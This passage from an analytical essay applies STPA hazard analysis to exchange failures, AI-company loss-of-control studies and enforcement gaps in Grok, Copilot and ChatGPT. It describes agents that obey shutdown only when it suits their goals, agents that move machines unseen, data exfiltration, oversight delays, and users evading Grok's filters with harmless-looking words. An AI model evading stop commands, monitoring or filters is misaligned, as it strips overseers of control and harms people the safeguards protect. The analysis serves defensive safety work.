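Staff can also switch limits off. FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* reports that for more than two years GTS had no written rules on when staff could disable its price controls. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, still finds similar weaknesses. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, could not justify them, or had no adequate procedure for ensuring that temporary changes were reversed. These cases come from firms that regulators faulted, so they cannot show how often limits work or how many losses they have prevented.

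### A stop that works

British rules now require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that immediately cancels unfilled orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. At Knight, such a switch could not have undone completed trades, so its value would have depended on how soon somebody used it. A disconnected broker cannot fill its customers' orders, so staff who are unsure of the problem may hesitate to disconnect. A firm can reduce that hesitation by deciding in advance how large an unexplained position must be before staff disconnect the system, and it can add an automatic limit in case they are too slow.

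Someone also has to check that the stop has worked. On the evening of 23 January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange switched on its backup trading system for maintenance. When they later tried to shut it down, they sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), an automatic check then failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff attributed the failure entirely to unfinished maintenance and marked it as resolved.

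Both systems were running overnight, and the backup sent quotes with a price of zero for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities. A program that supplied market data to the main system recorded those securities as already quoted that day. The main system therefore treated them as if the opening auction, which sets the first price of the day, had already taken place.

Staff discovered the running backup at 1:48 in the morning, shut it down and restarted the main system. The restart cleared the false records, but the data program then supplied them again. At 9:30 the exchange opened 2,824 securities without an auction. At 9:48 it told its members that all systems were working, and staff did not discover that the auctions had not taken place until about 10:09. The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades, paid over $5.77 million in claims and later paid a $9 million penalty.

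The shutdown command was correct but was sent to the wrong place, which is a flaw in the control path. As at Knight, staff then made a repair that left a misleading flag in use. The exchange now checks during start-up that the backup is off, and staff need a second person's approval before marking a failed check as resolved. It also monitors whether each auction has taken place, whereas previously it checked only whether each security was open for trading, which was true of all 2,824.

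## How STPA searches for execution flaws, and what it has found in AI systems

Staff at the New York Stock Exchange learned that a shutdown command could go to the wrong system only after one did. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for such flaws beforehand. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards (dangerous system states) that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure. Next, they take each control action and ask when it would be hazardous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each answer is an unsafe control action. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could come about.

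Leveson and Thomas divide the last step of STPA into two searches. The analyst first looks for reasons a controller might give an unsafe command, then for reasons a safe command might have no effect or the wrong effect. The second search is needed because the first would miss accidents in which the controller gave the right command.

### Searching the control path and the process

To search for execution flaws, the analyst writes down what "not executed" and "improperly executed" would mean for a given control action. For the aircraft brake command in the handbook's main example, these terms mean no braking and too little braking. The analyst then looks for causes in the control path and the controlled process.

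| Where the flaw is | Not executed | Improperly executed |
|---|---|---|
| Control path | The actuator does not receive the command, does not respond to it, or responds without affecting the process | The command arrives in the wrong form, the actuator responds badly, the effect reaches the process in the wrong form, or the actuator acts without a command |
| Controlled process | The process does not respond | The process responds badly, or acts without a command |

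Leveson and Thomas also list typical causes. Commands can arrive out of order. Two controllers can send conflicting commands, and the actuator may prioritize the wrong one. Equipment can wear out or be misconfigured. An analyst who is also concerned with security asks how an attacker could cause each failure.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list single causes, such as "loss of power", instead of writing out a scenario. A list doesn't show how causes can combine. At Knight Capital, "missed server" and "reused flag" would each have looked minor on such a list.

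### The eight cells

The search for unsafe control actions follows a fixed pattern, but the search for scenarios is looser, and some practitioners complained that it "feels ad-hoc". *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sets out a stricter procedure with four classes of scenario. Class 1 explains why a controller would give an unsafe command with good information, and class 2 why it would do so with bad information. Execution is covered by class 3, an unsafe control path, and class 4, unsafe process behaviour.

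To find execution scenarios, the analyst takes an unsafe control action, assumes the controller acted correctly instead, and looks for ways the same unsafe result could still occur. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's computer shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. If it had correctly left them running, the engines might still have received a shutdown command, perhaps from another controller or from a store of earlier commands. They might also have stopped without any command, such as by running out of fuel.

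Doing this for each of the four types of unsafe control action gives eight cells:

| Type | Unsafe control path (class 3) | Unsafe process behaviour (class 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller gives the command, but the process does not receive it | The process receives the command but does not respond |
| Provided | The controller gives no command, but the process receives one | The process receives no command but acts as if it had |
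| Timing | The controller gives the command at the right time, but the process receives it early, late or out of order | The process receives the command at the right time but responds early, late or out of order |
| Duration | The controller gives the command for the right length of time, but the process receives it for too long or too short a time | The process receives the command for the right length of time but responds for too long or too short a time |

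The "provided" row contains the reverse case, in which the process acts without a command from the controller. This case is easy to overlook because people who check whether their commands worked seldom check for effects they did not command.

In Thomas's method, analysts write these broad scenarios first and look for remedies before going into detail. A mechanical lock that kept the engines running until the lander touched the ground would deal with many causes at once, including some nobody had thought of. Where no such remedy exists, analysts ask specialists what could cause the scenario, both with and without a component failure.

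### An order to disable a tool for under-18s

Suppose a company's chatbot has a live-camera tool that comments on whatever a phone's camera is pointed at. The safety team decides that the tool is unsafe for children and orders it disabled for under-18 accounts, at once and until further notice. Some blind adults use the tool to read their medicine labels, so disabling it for them would also be hazardous.

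The safety team is the controller. The control path is a central store of settings and the software that copies them to the company's servers. The controlled process is the tool as the servers run it in the app and on the website, which are deployment surfaces, or routes by which users reach the AI model.

| Type | Unsafe control path | Unsafe process behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The setting reaches the app's servers but not the website's | The website's servers receive the setting, but their code never checks it |
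| Provided | The copying software drops the age condition, so the servers receive an order to disable the tool for everyone | The servers receive the correct order but treat adults with no recorded birth date as children |
| Timing | The setting goes out with a weekly update and arrives four days late | The setting arrives at once, but the servers apply it only to new sessions, so a child who is already connected keeps the tool |
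| Duration | A new software release overwrites the setting after ten days | The setting remains in place, but after a restart the servers turn the tool on for everyone and do not read the setting again |

The two entries in the top row look the same to a child using the website, but they need different remedies. If the setting never reached the website's servers, the company needs a complete list of servers and confirmation from each. If the servers have the setting but their code ignores it, every server will confirm that it has the setting and children will still have the tool, because the rule has no enforcement point there.

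A test of the tool itself would reveal both faults. Staff could sign in to every surface with a child's test account and try to use the camera. Repeating the test in sessions that were already open, after restarts and after each release would cover timing and duration. Testing with an adult's account would cover the reverse case. But the test accounts would probably all have birth dates, so staff would miss the adults without one unless somebody had thought to include them.

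The boundaries between cells also depend on how the analyst draws the control structure. A 15-year-old who signed up as a 30-year-old will keep the camera tool. To the safety team, this is unsafe process behaviour, because the servers received the order but a child still has the camera. If the analyst treats the servers as a lower-level controller that decides whom the order covers, the fault is false information about age, and the remedy is better age checks.

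The eight cells cover every combination of place and type, but an analyst can fill in a cell and still miss its most likely cause. Thomas suggests that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof could show that the analyst had considered every cell, but not that they had found every cause that belongs in each one.

### Does the stricter procedure find more?

*STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) lists 14 examples of the procedure's use in nuclear power, space, aviation, cars, communications and software. The procedure had by then been in trial use for eight years. Thomas reports that it revealed previously overlooked scenarios in every case. Its drawbacks were that it had more rules and took longer to teach, and it was unclear whether it also took longer to carry out.

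These claims come from the method's developer, who also took part in several of the applications. The list does not include the number of new scenarios or their severity. Analysts who re-examine a system with any method usually find something new, so a fair test would give another team the same amount of time to analyze the system with the older procedure.

Leveson and Thomas describe a better test of STPA as a whole. In some comparisons, analysts studied systems that had already had an accident, without knowing about it, and only the analysts using STPA found its cause. Their not knowing makes hindsight less of a problem, though this account too comes from the method's developers.

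### Three studies of AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for research on secret code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so other models and human auditors check the agent's work. Mylius took this system from other researchers' outline of how a company might argue that such an arrangement is safe. He listed six possible losses and 18 hazards, then focused on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. He wrote example scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

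*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of causes for other analysts to use as prompts. The table covers the controller, the controlled process, actuators, sensors and delays. Each entry links a hazard and a control action to a scenario and the AI characteristics behind it. Analysts can read the table from effect to cause when studying a particular system, or from cause to effect when choosing safeguards.

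*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* covers a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. Its four analysts define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. Their STPA treated a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent as controllers. It identified seven control actions and 22 ways those actions could be unsafe. The analysts also used one method to look for gaps in companies' published safety plans and another to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to create a hazard.

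The three studies are not fully independent. Sean Fillingham worked on both of the later ones, and Mylius is thanked in both for sharing experience or comments.

### Commands that are sent and do nothing

One of Mylius's scenarios is a clear case of inadequate execution. The managing software commands the agent to clear its memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory in place. The software continues as if the reset had worked, and nothing checks whether it did. The agent therefore carries information from one task to the next, which the company had meant to prevent. Testing the reset function and checking the memory after each reset would address the bug and the missing check.

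Mylius lists this as a command that the controller did not provide, although the software did send it. Barrett and colleagues also don't clearly separate commands that were never sent from commands that were not carried out, in an example about switching off an AI system. They classify the failure as an unsafe control action, but describe an AI that complies only when the command does not interfere with its goals. The classification is right if the operators never send the command because they misjudge those goals, but if they send it and the AI does not comply, the fault is unsafe process behaviour.

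In both cases the analysts found the scenario, which matters more than how they labelled it. But an analyst who treats failed execution as another kind of missing command may never consider the other ways execution can fail. An analyst who notes that a shutdown command might have no effect should also ask whether its effect could come too late or wear off.

The 2026 study kept the classes separate. Its analysts had a language model write loss scenarios for each unsafe control action in all four of Thomas's classes, which produced about 250. Many were too specific to be useful, so another instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general ones. Seven of these concern the control path:

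- The connection to the agent may be broken.
- A stop command may go to the wrong copy of the agent.
- The agent may have moved to another machine without the controller's knowledge.

The others include a stop command that another controller has to relay but may fail to. About as many concern process behaviour. Automated systems may already have picked up the agent's harmful output by the time the stop command arrives. Or the command may interrupt the agent after it has deleted something but before it has replaced it, leaving the system broken. In that case obeying the command promptly causes the harm, so the designers need to decide how the agent can stop safely halfway through a task.

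### Thirty minutes to review an agent's work

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* concludes that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid control actions ineffective. It cites the delay of about 30 minutes that OpenAI reported between the end of an agent's interaction and human review. At an assumed rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent would take 180 actions in that time.

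Long sessions make the delay worse. According to the analysts, OpenAI and Anthropic both described monitoring that reviews sessions after they end, and some tasks last for hours or a whole day. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change one minute into a three-hour session. The agent takes more than 1,000 further actions before the session ends, and the review comes almost three and a half hours after the change. By then, the oversight team can only try to reverse what the agent did.

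Other controls act sooner than the monitor. The companies' published descriptions include automatic blocks on some risky actions, and a person normally reviews the agent's code before it enters the company's shared codebase. The change waits for that review, so a delay in monitoring does less harm. But the reviewer may approve the change before the monitor's assessment arrives.

Much of this delay occurs before the stop command is issued, which makes the late command an unsafe control action rather than a case of inadequate execution. The analysts say the command might come too late mainly because the team's decision procedure is slow or the warning reaches the team late. The distinction affects where a company should spend its effort, since a faster stop button saves only seconds if it takes half an hour to notice the problem.

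Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to handle, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. The 2026 analysts propose that companies detect when an agent is outpacing its oversight, and slow the agent down or hold back its output until the oversight catches up. This would work even if reviewers got no faster, but it would give up some of the speed that makes the agent worth using, so managers will be tempted to set the limit too high.

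### Control actions with no named executor

To find gaps in published plans, the analysts first compiled a description of how a generic AI company says it governs its models, using companies' safety documents and laws. They recorded 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a control action, a process and a source of feedback, and noted about 50 points where these were incomplete or inconsistent.

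Four of the control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the second and fourth of these. The analysts also found that the documents name an officer who can allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict its use.

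When a public document does not name the person responsible for pausing a model, outsiders cannot check whether that person has the authority and information to do it. Someone may still do the job, as the analysts acknowledge, and a company may have good reasons not to publish its internal arrangements. But if nobody has a required job, a rule can fail at two levels. For example, if the law requires an incident report and nobody at the company is responsible for sending one, the legislature's order is not carried out, and nobody within the company gives the order to report.

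Mylius describes a related problem that arises even when somebody has the job. Security staff detect that the agent has tried to send code outside the company, but managers want the research finished and the staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. The Herald's officers also faced a conflict between a safety instruction and pressure to keep to a schedule. Naming an executor would therefore help only if the company also gave that person the authority to overrule people who want to carry on.

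### How far to trust the results

None of the three studies examined a real company from the inside. Mylius worked from other researchers' outline, and the 2026 analysts reconstructed a typical company from public documents. The analysts found more usable material than they had expected, but they did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they did not rank the hazards because they had no data on how often things go wrong. Barrett and colleagues considered only a simple loop in which people control a process containing AI while it is in use. They left out the managers and regulators above those people, and therefore most of the levels at which an order's meaning can change.

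The results also depend on who does the analysis. The 2026 analysts accept that others could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They argue that STPA makes these choices visible, so others can challenge them. The language model they used may also be biased towards some kinds of scenario. The analysts checked its output and describe the scenarios as candidates, not a complete list.

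Nobody has yet shown that STPA finds more in AI systems than another careful method would. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but did not run one for comparison and acknowledges that other systematic methods might reach similar results. Barrett and colleagues made no comparison either.

Mylius suggests that an AI company start small, with one or two people analyzing a single threat, then record the hours spent and compare the results with the hazards it already knew about. Google piloted STPA on the reliability of its services with two engineers working part-time for five months. According to the account Mylius cites, which Thomas co-wrote, the engineers found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

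For outside checks, the 2026 analysts recommend that companies track how long they take to intervene after an alert, how much of the agents' work they monitor, and how many exceptions to the rules they have allowed. Companies would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. The auditor could then compare the time a company needs to intervene with the time an agent needs to do damage.

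## AI safeguards that downstream software did not enforce

The STPA studies of AI examined hypothetical companies or ones that analysts had pieced together from public documents, but faults have also occurred in released products. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) each acknowledged that a product had done something that a company rule or a customer's setting prohibited.

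### From a written policy to what the user can do

Suppose a company decides that its chatbot must not write sexual content for anyone under 18. The decision may pass through six layers before it affects a user, and any of them can fail to carry it out.

| Layer | What it contributes | How the rule can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Defines what the chatbot must not do, and for whom | Nobody turns it into work for the engineers |
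| Training | Makes the model likely to refuse | The model sometimes complies anyway |
| System prompt | Puts the company's instructions ahead of the user's message | On one surface, the prompt omits the rule or the user's age |
| Filter | Scans requests or answers and blocks some of them | A user finds wording that the filter misses |
| Product settings | Turn features on or off for each kind of account | The setting covers the app but not the website |
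| Permissions | Limit the files and tools that the model can reach | Staff have granted wider access than they realise |

Training and the system prompt influence what the model does, but the model may still produce prohibited content. Filters, settings and permissions work outside the model, so they can stop an answer that the model generates. They still need the right information, though. For example, a filter can't apply an age limit if it doesn't receive the user's age from the sign-up database.

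### Deciding a rule and enforcing it

*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), a computer security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the policy decision point from the policy enforcement point. The decision point grants or denies access and logs the result. It then sends a command to the enforcement point, which opens, monitors and closes the connection between the user and the resource. In STAMP's terms, the decision point is a controller and the enforcement point is its actuator. Because the decision point logs its decision before the enforcement point acts, a correct denial in the log does not prove that the connection was blocked.

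NIST compares the arrangement to airport security. Passengers pass one checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted equally. The checkpoint cannot enforce rules past that point, so NIST advises keeping the trusted area as small as possible and moving the checks closer to what they protect. The checkpoint also cannot stop someone who reaches the gates through another door.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, sets out the principle of complete mediation: a system must check every access to every object for authority, whichever route the request takes. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls this the core of access control today. It also quotes the paper's warning that design and implementation flaws leave ways around the intended limits, even in systems whose builders made security an important objective.

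NIST intends its principles for work within an organisation or with its partners, not for anonymous public or consumer services. They apply directly to an office assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot. The distinction between deciding and enforcing is still useful for public chatbots, but the company knows much less about who is asking.

### Grok: one image generator, three surfaces

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law, describes what happened to that rule. People could reach Grok in three ways. They could address the @Grok account in a public thread on the social network X, use a private chat inside X, or go to a standalone app and website.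 From July 2025 the same image generator, Grok Imagine, served all three.

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. The button took users to the standalone website. Within days, users were making sexualised images of real people, including children, and getting past the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them of children. The commissioner took no position on the exact number.

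X Corp., which runs the social network, and xAI told the commissioner that they became aware of the problem on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked such images from the @Grok account and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. It applied the same block to the chat inside X and to standalone Grok on 14 January. By the companies' own account, the first technical block came 11 days after they learned of the problem, and the other two came six days after that.

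Reporters found almost immediately that the limits did not apply everywhere. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that the standalone app still made images for non-subscribers. According to TechSpot, the limit on X stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in its app.

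X's statement of 14 January, which DW quotes, announced measures for "the Grok account" and for "Grok in X". Matthews (2026) pointed out in the Washington Times the next day that it did not mention the standalone site. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, said that he could still produce photorealistic nudity on that site. Journalists at the Guardian used the standalone app to turn photographs of clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis. Diciu reported for the British broadcaster LBC that the journalists then posted the clips on X without any sign of moderation.

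These tests are hard to reconcile with xAI's account that the block covered standalone Grok from 14 January. Perhaps the block had not yet reached all the servers, or was weaker on standalone Grok, or covered fewer kinds of request. Outsiders cannot tell which, but in any of these cases a company could truthfully report that it had installed a safeguard while users noticed little difference.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured the change on X. About half of the 20,000 images it sampled from the @Grok account around the New Year showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent. The subscription limit, the new block and the removal of offending accounts came in the same fortnight, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall. The standalone Grok app and website could still make far more explicit images.

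An unrestricted surface also weakens the limits on other surfaces, because people can switch to it. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a prohibited image, 800 of them on a surface whose filter stops 95 per cent of attempts and 200 on a surface with no filter. If nobody switches, 240 succeed. If half of the people stopped by the filter try the other surface, 620 succeed. Making the filter perfect would reduce that only to 600. If both surfaces had the 95 per cent filter instead, and half of the people it stopped tried once more with the same chance of success, about 74 would succeed.

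The written policy covered every surface, and the products' failure to carry it out counts as inadequate execution. The order of 8 January was a wrong control action because it was too narrow. It applied only to the @Grok account, so the software could have executed it perfectly while standalone Grok carried on as before.

xAI's privacy assessment may help explain the narrowness. The company had not assessed @Grok separately because it regarded the account as merely "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok publishes its pictures to everyone who can see the thread, whereas the other surfaces show them only to the user unless the user shares a link. The same image generator can create different hazards depending on what surrounds it.

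xAI continued the repairs for months. It refined its classifiers (programs that label requests or images as permitted or prohibited), improved its detection of requests to remove clothing, and stopped non-paying users from making images in one part of the standalone service. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter uploaded photographs of himself. Grok undressed him on the app, on the website and inside X, and the website did not require an account. Social Media Today cites a Reuters report from early February and a Wired investigation from months later, both of which found that the problem continued.

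X Corp. told the commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner replied that half of an unknown total could still be a large number, and that xAI had supplied no figures for standalone Grok. In June 2026 the commissioner considered the complaint unresolved. The companies declined to suspend Grok Imagine but agreed to a yearly independent audit of the safeguards on all three surfaces.

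### Copilot and the confidential e-mails

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's documents and e-mails. Administrators can set it to exclude anything with a given label, such as "Confidential". Microsoft says in its documentation that an excluded item may still appear among the sources listed under an answer, but Copilot does not use its contents.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked. When asked about an invented "Project Bunny" mentioned in a labelled e-mail, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. For some time before the test, however, Copilot had been summarising labelled e-mails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, which Microsoft attributed to a "code issue". E-mails in other folders do not appear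 to have been affected.

Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a repair was reaching customers by 10 February. Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the fault began, but it can hardly have begun before the middle of 2025. Microsoft extended the rule to e-mail between June and September of that year, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), a copy of a Microsoft notice. The preview of that extension had no alerts or audit records, so administrators who tried it had no log to show them that the rule was missing some messages.

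The consequences seem to have been limited. Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, since the e-mails were the user's own. A notice about the fault appeared on a support site for the health service in England. According to a BBC report carried by Ada Derana, the contents of any e-mails Copilot processed stayed with the people who wrote them, and no patient information was exposed.

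Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is probably accurate. An administrator who opened the settings would have found the right rule switched on, with the right label, but the software did not enforce it for two folders. Confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, as Office365ITPros observes, so testing that folder should have been an obvious step.

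Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint also failed to apply the rule to files saved on a laptop, though this gap was not a coding error. A Microsoft service looked up each file's label by the file's address in Microsoft's cloud storage. Files saved on a laptop have no such address, so the service found no label. This resembles Leveson's case of an actuator that lacks an input it needs. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's notice of the fix, in which the Office program reads the label from the file and passes it on. Microsoft planned to introduce this between mid-April and the end of June 2026.

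Enforcement can also work properly on a bad decision. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, Fortune, December 2026) reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much that includes. If a folder of redundancy plans is open to the whole company, Copilot is applying the permissions correctly when it quotes from the plans. A better enforcement point would not help, because the permissions themselves need correcting.

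### ChatGPT and accounts registered to minors

In April 2025, TechCrunch reporters opened ChatGPT accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17 and gave the chatbot the prompt "talk dirty to me". It refused only once, according to Preston (2025) at The Verge. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) reports that the chatbot sometimes encouraged these users to ask for something more explicit.

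OpenAI confirmed the finding. It said that its policies did not allow such responses for users under 18, blamed a bug, and said it was deploying a fix. It also said that its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, restricts this kind of content. It is hard to establish when the rule stopped working, or whether it ever worked, because the fault came to light only through the reporters' test on or before 28 April.

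The reporters had registered as minors, so the company held the information that the rule required. That rules out a common reason age limits fail, which is that children lie about their age. Either the age did not reach the part of the system that should have used it, or it did and the model answered anyway. The word "bug" fits both failures, but engineers would need to repair the connection for the first, and train the model further or add a filter outside it for the second.

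OpenAI later described an arrangement that relies less on the model's judgement about each request. OpenAI (2025) wrote in October that it was building a system to predict whether a user is under 18, and that it automatically sends users it identifies as minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. This routing is an enforcement point, but it comes early in the conversation, so how well it protects a child depends on how well the restrictions inside that version work.

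### One checkpoint, close to the model

All three of Grok's surfaces used the same image generator. A check attached to the generator would have covered all three, as well as the "Edit Image" button and any surface xAI added later. Complete mediation requires this, and NIST advises placing the check near the resource.

However, the generator may lack information that the surface has. X's restriction on pictures of people in underwear applied only in countries where such images are illegal, so a central check would need the user's location. Other rules depend on the user's age or on whether the picture will be public. Every surface would have to pass that information to the generator, and any that failed to would recreate the ChatGPT problem.

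A single checkpoint is also a single point of failure. The 737's two hydraulic systems gave no protection against a fault in the valve they shared, and a classifier that misses the word "floss" will miss it on every surface that uses that classifier. Companies can keep further checks on each surface, but these add much less if they use the same classifier. A program that everything is routed through may also fail to examine everything. Copilot's rule nominally covered all e-mail, but its enforcement skipped two folders.

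### Refusing when the answer is unknown

Besides complete mediation, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommends fail-safe defaults, which means denying access unless something explicitly permits it. Copilot's label rule instead let it use a file unless it found a prohibited label, so a label it could not read had the same effect as no label. If Copilot had needed confirmation that the label had been checked and found acceptable, it could not have used the files on laptops. It probably could not have used the e-mails in Sent Items either, provided that the faulty code skipped the check rather than returning a wrong result.

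Such a rule also blocks harmless material. Until Microsoft found a way to read the labels, it would have kept employees from using Copilot on any file stored on their own machines, and many customers would presumably have switched it off.

eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* reports that when OpenAI's age prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the version for under-18s. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are minors and the system is unsure about one in five users in both groups. The default then protects 20,000 minors and restricts 180,000 adults, who must prove their age to lift the restrictions. That may well be worthwhile if proving one's age is easy and the content is harmful to children. It would be harder to defend for a tool that adults depend on, such as a camera that reads medicine labels to blind people.

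Office software often starts from the opposite default. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a control, introduced in August 2026, that keeps Copilot from drawing on e-mails from outside the organisation. The control is off until an administrator turns it on. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made policy to detect sensitive information in what employees type to Copilot, but it starts in simulation mode, which records events without blocking them. Simulation lets administrators find out which legitimate work a rule would interrupt, but they may never turn on blocking afterwards, and a rule in simulation can look much like an enforced one in a list of policies.

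### Testing the effect on every surface

Customers, reporters and outside researchers found most of these faults by using the product, without needing access to the code. A company could run the same kinds of tests before each release, and it would know all of the product's interfaces, which outsiders may not.

Testing Grok on three surfaces, with free and paid accounts and with photographs of men and of women, already requires 12 combinations. The reporter who uploaded pictures of himself found a failure that a tester using only pictures of women would have missed. Each combination also needs many attempts, because a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. If a safeguard fails on 5 per cent of attempts, 20 attempts have only a 64 per cent chance of revealing the flaw (1 − 0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 to reach 95 per cent. A program could run all 708 attempts (12 × 59) after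 every change, with a person checking the doubtful results.

Those figures are reliable only if testers ask the way users will. xAI's filters looked for key words such as "child", and users got round the safeguards with words that nobody had thought to include. A fixed set of tests would soon stop finding anything new, so companies also need people who try to defeat the rule. The yearly audit that X Corp. and xAI accepted should help show whether the safeguards work at all, but the worst of the Grok episode lasted less than three weeks, so the commissioner also asked for regular monitoring between audits.

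### Alarms for settings and alarms for results

A drift alarm compares the settings in force with the approved settings and alerts staff when they differ. It suits faults like the one at Knight Capital, where one server lacked the new code. It would also catch a release that overwrote an age limit, or an administrator who widened access to a folder and forgot to narrow it again.

An alarm that compares the approved policy with the policy in force would have missed the Copilot fault, because the two were identical. To catch that fault, the alarm has to check Copilot's output. An organisation could keep a labelled e-mail about an invented project in every folder and have a program ask Copilot about each one every hour. If Copilot described the contents, staff would know within the hour, without waiting for a customer to complain. The same method would work for ChatGPT with test accounts of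 different ages.

This kind of alarm rarely gives false warnings, because Copilot has no legitimate reason to summarise the planted message. False warnings matter because controllers at Haneda had learned to disregard a warning that was often wrong. But the alarm covers only the places where somebody has planted a message. An organisation that planted messages only in the inbox would have seen nothing wrong in January 2026.

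None of these companies has published a trial comparing remedies. The case for the remedies rests on how the failures happened and on partial evidence from X, where the share of revealing images fell sharply after xAI added a block on one surface while another remained open.

### The objection that these are ordinary bugs

A software engineer might say that these cases do not need a theory of accidents, because they are ordinary faults that users report and engineers repair. That is a fair description of the e-mails in Sent Items, and it may also be fair for ChatGPT. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is also decades older than STAMP, and an engineer who took it seriously would have tested every folder without drawing a control structure.

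The description fits the other cases less well, because the problem lay in what the designers of each part assumed about the other parts. The service that looked up labels by cloud address, the "Edit Image" button that sent people from X to the standalone site, and the January limit on the @Grok account all worked as intended. An engineer would have found no faulty code in any of them, just as investigators found no broken component in the English chemical reactor.

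A STAMP analysis also examines what the company could observe. Beyond the fault in the code, an analyst would ask why Microsoft learned from its customers that the rule had failed, and who at OpenAI was supposed to check what a 14-year-old's account could do. Those questions lead to tests and alarms that would also catch the next fault, whatever its cause. This argument rests on what the method makes people look for. The benefit has not been measured, and nobody has shown that an STPA analysis would have found any of these faults in advance.

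X Corp. and the commissioner judged the same response by different standards. In an assessment updated in March 2026, X Corp. wrote that the incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its incident response protocol, because staff had removed images and added safeguards. The commissioner considered whether the safety constraint held, and found the response insufficient and too slow because people could still make the images.

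## Instructions and stop commands to AI agents

The safeguards on Grok, Copilot and ChatGPT limit what a model writes or draws. An AI agent is a model that also acts, by running commands, editing files or sending messages through tools. An agent that does not carry out an instruction can therefore delete someone's database. Between July 2025 and April 2026, three users reported that agents had deleted their data despite instructions that should have prevented it.

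### From a sentence to an action

Suppose a user tells an agent to suggest which e-mails to delete, but to delete none until the user agrees. The agent's software adds this sentence to the context, a running text that also holds the developer's standing instructions and everything that has happened so far. The software then repeats a cycle:

1. It sends the context to the model.
2. The model writes the next step, such as a command to search the inbox.
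3. The software runs the command.
4. It adds the result to the context and starts again.

The user's sentence takes effect in step 2 as one of many pieces of text that influence the model's choice. Nothing in step 3 compares the command with the sentence unless somebody has written a program to do so. If the model writes a delete command and the account permits deletion, the e-mail is deleted. The sentence is a request to a lower-level controller, whereas a lock would be enforced in step 3 whatever the model decides.

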